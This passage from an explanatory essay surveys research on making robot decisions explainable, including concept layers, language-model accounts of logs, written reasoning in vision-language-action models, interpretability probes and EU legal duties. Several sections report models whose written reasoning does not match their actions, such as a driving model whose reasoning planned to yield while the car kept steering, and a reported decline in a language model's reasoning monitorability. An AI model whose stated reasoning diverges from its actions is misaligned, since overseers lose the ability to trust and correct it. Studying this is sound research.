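Suppose an expert pilot's pitch command is 7, and "lead pursuit" and "climb" are present. If each contributes 2 and the absent "lag pursuit" contributes 3, the network's command and labels are correct, but its explanation omits the largest contribution. The sufficiency penalty discourages this because the concepts that are present account for only 4 of the 7.

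The necessity condition is strange if applied strictly. A car's output ought to change when a cyclist appears, and the sufficiency and presence conditions require "close to cyclist" to matter when it is present. The conditions seem to conflict, though training only trades off their penalties and doesn't have to satisfy all of them exactly.

Rountree and colleagues evaluate the result with a different calculation. In their main task, a simulated aircraft follows another. The four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and two are present at any time. The researchers compare, for example, situations in which the aircraft is in lead pursuit and climbing with similar ones in which it is diving instead. "Lag pursuit" is absent from both, so swapping its value between them should not move the controls. They measure how far each concept whose label stays the same moves the output,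 and add up the share due to the concepts that are present.

| Task | CCW-Net | Same design without the four penalties | CW-Net | Share if all concepts contributed equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Car-racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% | 33% |

CW-Net did no better than an even spread, although it labelled the aircraft concepts correctly 91% and 98% of the time for the two pairs. Units that should have been inactive were moving the controls about as much as the units on display. This does not mean that half of CW-Net's decisions came from absent concepts, because the aircraft measure leaves out the effect of the concept that changed. Information reached the output only through the concept layer, as Kenny and colleagues promised, but the labels still described that information poorly.

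Most of the improvement comes from the network's design, not from mediation analysis. Using vectors can't explain the improvement in the racing game, because each concept there was a single number. Without the four penalties, CCW-Net already reaches 88.1% and 87.5%, and the remaining gain in the racing game is within the margin of error. In a test on photographs of 200 bird species, also without the penalties, the new design scored 91.3%, against 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model. The design may also make the network less accurate at copying the original driver. In the racing game, CCW-Net's copying error was 0.0419, against 0.0015 for CW-Net, though both could complete the track.

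Nobody has yet tried CCW-Net on a real car or tested it with drivers, and the comparison used versions of CW-Net trained for these tasks, not the one in Motional's robotaxi. The most useful finding for that car may be the effect of wrong labels. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, the share running through the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in that set of trials. Concept accuracy hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop.

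## Explanations that language models write for robots

A language model can describe almost anything the robot encounters, and people can ask it for more detail, whereas a concept layer can report only the things its engineers named in advance. Builders may have a language model write an account of what happened from the robot's records, or they may have the network that moves the robot write out its reasoning before the robot acts. Some researchers instead study the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the camera image and the movement. With any of these methods, the explanation is faithful only if something links it to what the robot did.

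### Accounts written from the robot's records

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes an early system in which a language model explains a robot's failures from its records. Software first identifies objects, their positions relative to each other, and sounds. Whenever something changes, it writes a line of text with the time, the robot's action and what the sensors picked up. The language model then checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal of its plan. If the robot missed one, the model uses the earlier lines to find the cause. If the robot achieved them all but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

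In one test, a robot that was supposed to boil water tried to put a pot on the stove with nothing in its gripper. The record included the sound of something dropping eight seconds earlier, and the language model correctly answered that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

In 100 simulated cases where the software had perfect information about the objects, human evaluators judged the explanations correct and informative for 88% of failures in carrying out a plan and 84% of failures in the plan itself. In 30 cases with a real robot arm, the figures were 69% and 79%. Without sound, the figure for failures in carrying out a plan fell from 69% to 50%.

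However, a person steered the real arm by remote control, following a plan the researchers supplied. The system could still explain why a pot fell, because a camera and a microphone can detect that. But the test could not show whether the system can explain why a robot chose one movement over another, since the arm did not choose its own movements.

The search robot's log might contain a poor floor estimate at 12:04 and a turn east at 12:05. A language model will readily write that the robot turned because of the estimate. That is correct if the planner chose east after comparing the corridors, but the robot may instead have turned because a track slipped. Unless the log also records the comparison, the model is guessing at the cause. The household experiment by Love and colleagues showed that a language model that reads all the logs at once may well include something false in its explanation.

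Some later systems tailor their explanations to the user. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes one for a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant. The language model receives a description of what the robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes, and is told to answer as if it were the robot. In one version, a second language model rewrites the answer to suit what the user already knows. Although the answer says "I", the language model did not carry out the robot's actions, and the record it used may leave out an order given ten minutes earlier.

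Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, give the language model less freedom. Their robot stores its experience in an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. In a mock factory task, a person and a robot inspected computer drive cases together, and software calculated the cost, duration and number of steps of each run. A value is typical if it lies in the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of the runs. For example, if ten runs took 40, 41, 42, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46, 60 and 75 seconds and the share is 80%, the range is 40 to 46 seconds, so a 60-second run is atypical.

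Logical rules then compare the runs, and the language model only rewords the result. Its versions were shorter and easier to read than the originals, and they scored as similar in meaning on an automatic measure. Such a measure may not detect one wrong word, such as "cheaper" for "more expensive". The comparison is also a limited explanation, because it can show that a run was unusually long but not why the robot did it that way.

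### A guide robot that describes its route

A person who cannot see a robot's surroundings depends heavily on how the robot describes them. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged guide robot with 12 people. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. As the robot led them down a hallway, a language model produced spoken remarks of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

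Each participant tried three versions on two routes. In one, the language model received only the obstacles the camera had detected, and the robot spoke every 3 seconds. In another, the model also received the planned path, and the robot still spoke every 3 seconds. In the third, the model received the path and a longer history of detections, and the robot spoke every 2 seconds.

Satisfaction with the explanations averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the version with the path at the slower pace, 3.30 for obstacles alone and 3.26 for the faster version. Trust averaged 3.81 at the slower pace and 3.49 at the faster one. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in satisfaction between the slower and faster versions was statistically significant, so the evidence for adding the path is weak. Trust and satisfaction were so closely correlated (0.95) that the two questionnaires may have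 measured much the same impression.

Such ratings do not show whether the explanations were faithful. The robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and one participant who noticed a mismatch was less satisfied. The two blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made it more trustworthy, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But it sometimes was guessing, as when the version without the path said "Continue forward safely" although the language model had no information about where the robot was going. The object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

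### Reasoning written before the robot moves

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one to write out its reasoning step by step before acting. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) and the driving model Alpamayo also reason in ordinary language before they move.

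DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, writes out its reasoning before it computes movements. When told to turn on a stove, it writes that the stove is on the table, that the arm is near it and that the next step is to turn the knob. It then computes ten small movements from the camera image, the instruction and this text. After the arm makes them, the model takes in a new camera image and writes new reasoning.

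This text is written before the robot moves and can influence the movement, unlike an account written from a log. But the network also uses the image and the instruction directly, so it could compute the movement without relying on the text. It could not skip a concept layer in this way. The problem also occurs outside robotics. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that the monitorability of that language model's written reasoning had decreased.

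*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. This differs from unfaithful reasoning. A robot that writes "pick up the mug" and then fumbles the mug has a faithfulness gap, even if the written plan guided its attempt.

### Changing the words

Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movement by changing the reasoning and seeing what the robot does. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials of each combination and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

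| Instruction | Written reasoning | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects swapped in | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct reasoning put in its place | 59.3% |

The two bottom rows share the same wrong instruction, so the 48-point difference between them comes from the text the researchers inserted. The reasoning therefore influences the arm, and a person can correct a robot by changing its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues report that in experiments by Zawalski and colleagues, rewriting the reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

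When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects, the robot still completed the original task in about three-quarters of trials. Anyone supervising it by reading the reasoning would have expected it to do something else. This shows that the robot can act correctly without following its written reasoning, but because the researchers planted the errors, it doesn't measure how often the model's own reasoning is wrong.

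Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The wrong instruction probably still affected the movements directly. The conflict between the two texts and the way the researchers inserted the reasoning may also have hurt performance.

The effect of the written reasoning on the robot's actions also depends on the task and the model. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a fixed goal already determined more of what the robot should do, swapping the objects in the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Trinh and colleagues also cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The model completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

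A gentler test cuts the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the robot choose an action after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how far that action is from the one it would have chosen after all of them. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the robot wrote no reasoning, probably because its developers had started from a model that could already act without it. Such a robot may write a sensible explanation that has little effect on what it does.

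### Changing the scene

Researchers can also change what the robot sees and check whether its reasoning and movement change together. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to edit 66 driving scenes, adding hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. They then had the AI model Gemini judge how four driving models responded.

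| Driving model | Reasoning responded to the hazard | Planned path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best model changed its path appropriately in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning accounted for the change in only 5. Sometimes a model's reasoning described a response that the car did not carry out. In a scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's reasoning included a plan to yield, but the car steered without slowing down.

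None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so these low figures are weak evidence of how the models would drive on a real road. Foutter and colleagues describe their model as 1.6 times better than Alpamayo at matching reasoning to action, but the difference is about two scenes.

The researchers trained their model with a second program that checks whether the description fits the camera image, the justification follows from the description, the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. On about 20,000 unaltered German driving scenes, 61% of the model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43% for the model trained only to produce an accurate path. Gemini graded these results and had also labelled the examples used to train the checking program, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs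 that Gemini accepts.

A justification can also be consistent with the car's path without being faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A network could choose its path directly from the image and separately write a justification that fits. Their strict definition of faithfulness rules this out by requiring that the image affect the path only through the written reasoning. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning, the car would have to turn right. But the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so a car that met this definition could hardly steer. A more realistic definition would require the words to determine the manoeuvre and let the image determine the details of the path.

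Better driving does not guarantee better reasoning either. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, one with an extra round of trial-and-error training, on 200 driving samples. The extra training often improved the planned path even when an annotator judged that the reasoning was no better or did not fit the scene.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can look for the reasons behind a vision-language-action model's movements even if the model writes nothing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified the words that each of many neurons pushes the network towards. They then selected groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow", "high" and "low", and forced each group to stay active.

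In simulation, the arm moved on average 28% further with the "fast" group active than with the "slow" group. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest lifts, but the "high" group made little difference. The "slow" group also produced the slowest movements, but the researchers only calculated these while the arm carried out the unaltered movements. Activating random neurons had little effect.

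These results show that the groups can change a movement in the way their labels suggest, but not why the robot moved slowly on an earlier occasion. To explain that, researchers would need to check that the "slow" group was active at the time and that switching it off would have made the robot faster. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

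Information can also be present in a network without affecting what the robot does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models. A simple program could identify the type of instruction a model had received from its activations alone, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told one of the models, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task in 97% of 30 trials. A tool that reported "the robot registered the word 'not'" might describe the network accurately but would not explain why the robot went ahead.

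The models did need the instruction when the scene did not make the goal clear. On the same set of tabletop tasks that Trinh and colleagues used, π0.5's success rate fell from 93% to 6% without an instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines where π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, process such changes in wording.

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while it was attempting another. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, but two of the other models did so close to 50% of the time. A real arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

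They conclude that the model ties its movements to fixed positions rather than to objects. That conclusion may be too strong, because they inserted the activations into the last two of the 18 layers that generate movement, which is close to replaying the motor commands. Without the inserted activations, the same robot reached for the object in its new position.

### The case for fluent accounts

Language models are useful for explaining robots even when nobody can show that their explanations are faithful. An operator who hears that the floor looked weak can ask which scan showed it, how old the scan was and whether the robot checked again. A fixed display covers only the questions its designers thought of. An explanation of what went wrong can also help to fix the problem. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a planner given the explanation recovered from 79% of failures in carrying out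 a plan, compared with 42% without it.

Builders can also restrict a language model to facts in the log and make it cite the entry behind each statement, so that the operator can check it. Love and colleagues narrowed the model's material further, to the part of the software responsible for the decision. Joining two true entries with "because" can still produce a false explanation, so the language model should claim a cause only if the log shows how the robot made the choice. When the log doesn't show this, the search robot could say, "I turned east just after a scan showed a weak floor to the north, but my records don't show whether the scan affected the turn."

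## What rules demand and what complex systems can supply

"My records don't show whether the scan affected the turn" is a better answer than an invented cause, but an investigator would rather have the missing record. European law will soon require some robots to keep records and give people information about their decisions. These duties are narrower than they sound and apply to different robots from different dates.

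### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. The first group involves products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An AI system belongs to this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Reed Smith gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control as examples.

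*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies log contents, such as when the system ran and who verified a match, only for systems that identify people at a distance. If the search robot came under this article, it could probably comply by logging faults and emergency stops, without recording its scores of 5 points for north and 12 for east.

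*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the person or organisation that uses it professionally, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to read its logs. They must also describe its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer whose robot lacks this ability may therefore have nothing to describe under that requirement.

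Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. An operator can hardly interpret a robot's unexpected turn without an explanation, though the article doesn't prescribe one.

In the EU AI Act, only *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

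If a patrol robot matches a traveller's face to a watchlist and border officers refuse him entry because of the match, he could probably use this right. A person the search robot left lying in the north room would have a weaker claim, because the robot turned by itself and nobody at the rescue service used its output to decide anything about him. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

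The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties and changed which robots they cover.

| Robot | Source of the duties on logs, information and oversight | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One with an Annex III use, such as identifying people at a border | Articles 12 to 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| A surgical robot whose AI counts as high-risk | Articles 12 to 14, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
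| A factory robot whose AI counts as high-risk | Machinery law, through requirements the Commission has yet to add | By 2 August 2028 |
| A drone or self-driving car | Aviation or vehicle law, whose new rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No single date |

Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, which makes it unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

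If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a robot model before the relevant date, the Omnibus lets it keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include many rescue services, must still comply by August 2030.

For most industrial robots, the European Union's Machinery Regulation contains something closer to a duty to explain. Where relevant, an autonomous machine whose behaviour can develop by itself must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". "Operators" here includes people who clean, repair or move the machine. According to Eurotec's *New EU Machinery Regulation Shifts Safety Responsibilities to Machine Operators* (2026), the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. Because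 the duty covers planned actions, it would help the firefighter about to step into the corridor more than the investigator who arrives a week later. The duty is also limited by what engineers can build. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet one of the regulation's safety objectives, the manufacturer must get as close to it as possible.

The same regulation requires these machines to record data about the safety-related decisions their safety software makes and to keep the data for a year. It also requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years, so eighteen months after an accident, an authority might be able to find out which version was running but not what it had decided. Both requirements exist only so that manufacturers can show authorities that a machine complies, and neither gives an injured worker the right to see the records.

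### Levels of transparency and a recorder for robots

None of these laws sets a measurable level of transparency. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is an attempt to set one. It grades a system from 0, for no transparency, to 5, separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. The draft's levels for users are roughly as follows, with examples for the search robot.

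| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general account of how the system behaves | A manual with sample missions |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulated building to practise in |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | "Why did you turn east?" |
| 4 | An answer about a hypothetical situation, on request | "What would you do if the floor were sound?" |
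| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A commentary that skips what she already knows |

Separate grades are useful because a robot can inform its operator well while leaving bystanders unsure what it is doing. A higher level isn't always better, since continuous commentary could distract an operator watching three other robots. A grade also doesn't guarantee that the robot's explanations are faithful. A robot with a "Why?" button has the function that level 3 describes, but someone still has to test whether its answers give the real causes.

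Investigators need evidence more than conversation. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry a version of an aircraft's flight data recorder that continuously stores sensor data and relevant information about their internal state. Love and colleagues cite this proposal in arguing that robots should continuously log key events from sensing, decision-making and movement, since nobody can anticipate every question.

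Suppose the search robot's recorder holds these entries:

- 12:04:10: floor scan gives a 10% chance of collapse to the north
- 12:04:11: planner scores north at 5 and east at 12
- 12:04:12: planner sends the command to turn east
- 12:04:13: tracks turn as commanded, with the safety override inactive throughout

An investigator can use these to rule out the gas sensor and a slipped track. If she has the same version of the software, she can also test the cause by feeding it the recorded readings, lowering the chance of collapse to 3%, and seeing whether it now chooses north.

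The investigator can't learn from the recorder whether the floor would have held, whether someone lay in the north room beyond the sensors' reach, or why a fall carries a 100-point penalty. Replaying the software is most reliable for a single choice. If the robot had gone north, it would have collected readings that nobody has, so the investigator could only simulate what it would have done next. A robot driven by one large neural network may produce no scores to record between the camera image and the motor command. A replay could then show that changing the image changes the turn, but not which features of the image the network was using.

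### Finding the part that decided

Even with a complete recording, someone must find the few entries that answer a question. Love and colleagues automated this search with HEXAR, the method behind the household experiment in which a robot failed to fetch coffee because it was on its charger. HEXAR adds two layers to a robot without changing its existing software. The lower layer contains a program for each part of the robot, called an explainer, that receives information about that part and answers questions about it. In the upper layer, a selector receives the user's question and chooses which explainer should answer.

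For the household robot, the researchers deliberately gave each explainer a different technique.

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the user's request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Driving | A language model reads the navigation log, after software has removed repetitive lines |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to a different outcome |
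| Speaking | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
| Recommending a pizza | LIME, a method that ranks inputs by their influence on a decision, finds the ingredient that mattered most |

The selector starts with the robot's latest plan. If the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer, and if a step failed, it chooses the explainer for that step. If it finds neither, a language model chooses an explainer from the wording of the question. The selector also passes the explainer the task, the status of each step and the period in question. For example, when the user asks "Why didn't you bring it?", the selector finds that the driving step failed, and the driving explainer searches that part of the log and finds the charger.

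To test this, the researchers caused each of the 20 situations, for instance by blocking the robot's path or inserting a faulty plan. They ran each situation with three versions of the user's instruction and asked three questions per run, from a vague "What happened?" to a question about the specific problem. The selector chose the right explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. HEXAR's answers named the true cause and contained nothing false in 93% of cases, compared with 67% for the version that merged every explainer's answer and 66% for the single language model. HEXAR was also faster, averaging 1.7 seconds per answer on a consumer graphics card, compared with 10.1 for the merged version and 7.9 for the single model on the same hardware.

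The results for each part of the robot are more informative than the overall figures. The single language model was competitive on driving and planning, where HEXAR's explainers also used language models, and on the simplest skills. It did much worse on asking for help, which involves finding a person, approaching them, making the request and confirming the result, and the causal model was an advantage there. The merged answers mostly went wrong because the planner's explainer reported planning mistakes that hadn't happened. An explainer asked about a failure elsewhere in the robot will probably attribute it to its own part.

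The selector made its only error when a plan left out a trip to the living room. It classified the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?" as one about driving, and the driving explainer returned a message that it did not have enough information, which is about the best way for such a system to fail.

The search robot could fail in a worse way because its turn east leaves no failed step for the selector to find. If a gas sensor had tripped the override, "Why did you turn east?" would still sound like a question about the route, and the planner's explainer might cite the weak floor. Builders could reduce this risk by having the selector check for overrides before it reads the question. An action can also have causes in several parts of the system, as when a bad position estimate leads to a poor plan. HEXAR's general design allows several explainers to contribute, but the tested version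 always chose one, and Love and colleagues leave more complex dependencies between parts to future work.

### When no single robot decides

In a swarm, no single part may have made the decision. Suppose fifty small drones choose a corridor roughly as bees choose a nest site. Each drone inspects one corridor and then recruits others to it, continuing for longer if the corridor looks good. The recruits do the same, and after ten minutes nearly all the drones are in the east corridor, although none of them compared it with the north corridor. A recorder in any one drone might show only that the drone met a neighbour and followed it.

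Some researchers have therefore tried to make the state of the group visible instead. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2021), Roundtree, Cody and colleagues compared a display of every individual robot with a more abstract display of each group as a whole. Operators supervised simulated groups that had to choose among sites. The abstract display led to better performance overall and smaller differences between operators with different abilities. It shows the operator how far the group has progressed towards a choice, but not why the group favours one site.

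To answer that question, engineers could rerun the swarm in simulation. Suppose the drones choose east in 95 of 100 reruns with the weak north floor, but in only 10 of 100 when that floor is sound. The weak floor would then be a good explanation, even though no drone compared it with anything. If they chose east in only 55 of the reruns with the weak floor, the explanation would be that a few early recruits decided a nearly even choice. This method requires an accurate simulator and more time than an operator usually has.

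Research on what people want from robots' explanations is at an early stage. In *Outlining the Design Space of eXplainable Swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn surveyed 26 swarm experts about the questions a swarm should be able to answer. The survey can suggest what to build, but the experts were not operators in the middle of a rescue.

### How long the best answer takes

Even a single robot that can trace exactly how it made a decision may not have time to find the shortest good explanation. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) examines this problem for model reconciliation, which corrects the listener's understanding of the task until the robot's plan makes sense to her. The paper analyzes how hard it is to determine whether a limited number of corrections would be enough.

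Finding the corrections is hard because it requires one search inside another. The software has to find a set of corrections that leaves no alternative plan better than the robot's. Checking a single set can mean searching through a huge number of alternative plans, and the number of sets doubles with every extra difference between the two models. The researchers proved that the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which means it is as hard as any problem with this two-layered form. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve every such problem quickly.

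Suppose the search robot needs 10 milliseconds to test one set of corrections. If its model and the operator's differ in 20 facts, there are 1,048,576 possible sets, and testing all of them would take almost three hours. In one second, it can test the empty set, all 20 single corrections and 79 of the 190 pairs. With 10 differences, it could test every set of up to two corrections in 0.56 seconds. One or two corrections were enough in the planetary rover problem that Chakraborti and colleagues tested. The proof shows that nobody can promise a robot will always be fast enough, but not that it will usually be too slow.

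In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) similarly compared types of model that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision. In the table, "easy" means that computing time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

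| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

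Neural networks are never the easiest models to explain, but decision trees can also be hard to explain. Someone can trace a decision through the branches of a tree and still struggle to find the smallest set of inputs that explains it.

The work of finding the smallest guaranteeing set can grow quickly with the number of inputs. A program that tries everything has three options for each input: in the set, free and "yes", or free and "no". With n inputs, that makes 3ⁿ combinations. At a million combinations a second, 10 inputs take 0.06 seconds, 20 take 58 minutes and 30 take six and a half years. Better methods avoid much of this work, but a camera image has thousands of inputs.

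A robot with one second to answer can settle for a set of inputs that guarantees its decision but may not be the smallest. It can start with all the inputs and try dropping them one at a time, keeping any that the guarantee needs. This takes only one check per input, and no input left at the end can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Each check is easy for a tree or a linear model but may be hard for a neural network. Checking a sample of cases is faster, but the robot should then present the result as likely rather than certain.

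Reporting a recorded comparison avoids most of these searches. An answer such as "North scored 5 and east scored 12" is available as soon as the planner has chosen, and it is faithful. The robot could give that answer at once and work out a version suited to the operator while she decides whether she needs it. It could also prepare answers as it drives, since she is likely to ask about a turn away from the shortest route.

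### Whether capable robots have to be opaque

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that engineers should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of models that are hard to explain, such as neural networks. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, works in a way people can follow. Rudin argued that an explanation built afterwards can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

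She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. One of her examples is a short set of rules that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. She reasoned that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

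Her argument about explanations is weaker when applied to a single decision than to a whole model. A statement such as "The robot would have gone north if the chance of collapse had been below 4%" can be exactly right about one turn without describing what the robot would do elsewhere. But researchers have to test such a claim on the robot itself, not on a simplified copy.

The main argument for large networks is that robots rarely receive meaningful inputs. A single pixel means nothing, and engineers have not found a short list of rules that recognises a person through dust from any angle. Rudin pointed to networks that classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored examples that people can inspect. But vision-language-action models attempt to follow open-ended spoken instructions with a robot arm, a much broader task than recognising a bird in a photograph.

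Some evidence from robots favours dividing the software into parts. Love and colleagues cite *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2023), in which Gervet, Chintala and colleagues had robots look for objects in six unfamiliar homes. A modular system succeeded 90% of the time. A single end-to-end network, trained to turn camera images into movements, succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the real homes. The modular system also produced a map and a planned route, which people can inspect. But some of its parts were neural networks too, so the result supports having parts pass readable outputs to each other more than it supports making every part interpretable. Newer end-to-end networks might also do better.

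The self-driving planner CW-Net is weaker evidence that a system can be made readable with little loss of performance. Its developers say that the concept layer hardly affected its driving, but the layer's labels are so unreliable that it may not have made the planner very readable.

It seems reasonable, then, to require an interpretable model where a robot compares its options, and to accept large networks where it turns images into estimates. The search robot could use a neural network to estimate the chance of collapse and simple arithmetic to choose the corridor. An investigator could follow the choice exactly and test the estimate against other floors without understanding how the network produced it. This compromise isn't possible if a single network must do the whole job. A company that claims a dangerous task requires a single network should have to show that the divided version performed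 worse.

### What a short answer may leave out

Even when every step of a decision is readable, a short explanation has to omit some causes. "I turned east because the north floor might have collapsed" leaves out the extra time the east route takes. If the north floor had been sound, north would have scored 17 and east 12, so the robot accepted a delay to avoid the risk. The operator probably doesn't need that detail on a routine search, but she could object to the five extra minutes if someone may be bleeding in the room.

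Designers might tell the robot to mention a cause only if removing it would have changed the choice. The answer would then include the floor, because without the risk the robot would have gone north. It would leave out time, because east would still have won by 20 points to 8 if driving time carried no penalty. But the designers set the penalty at 1 point per minute, and if they had set it above 2.4, the robot would have gone north. An operator who thinks a minute should count three times as much as the designers assumed would not learn from the short answer that she disagrees with them.

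A better rule would let the robot omit a cause only if knowing it wouldn't change what the listener does next. The robot often can't predict that, so people have to decide in advance which causes each kind of listener must hear about. European law offers little guidance. Article 13 requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", and Article 86 leaves the deployer to choose the "main elements" of its own decision. Deployers and suppliers have an obvious interest in omitting whatever looks bad. For the search robot, the rescue service could require every answer to mention overrides, out-of-date maps and any extra time spent protecting the robot, with the full comparison one click away.

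## When the robot should speak, and how much it should say

Once a rescue service has decided which causes every answer must mention, it still has to decide when the robot should speak without being asked. Suppose the search robot also advises the firefighter on where to go next. It could explain each change of advice over his radio, but he needs to listen for other things too.

### What an explanation costs

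An explanation takes attention, so a firefighter listening to the robot may not hear the floor creak. It also takes time. If he stands still for each five-second message, twenty messages delay him by 100 seconds. Repetition also causes habituation, which means that people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it. After nineteen useless messages, he may ignore the twentieth, which concerns the floor he is about to cross.

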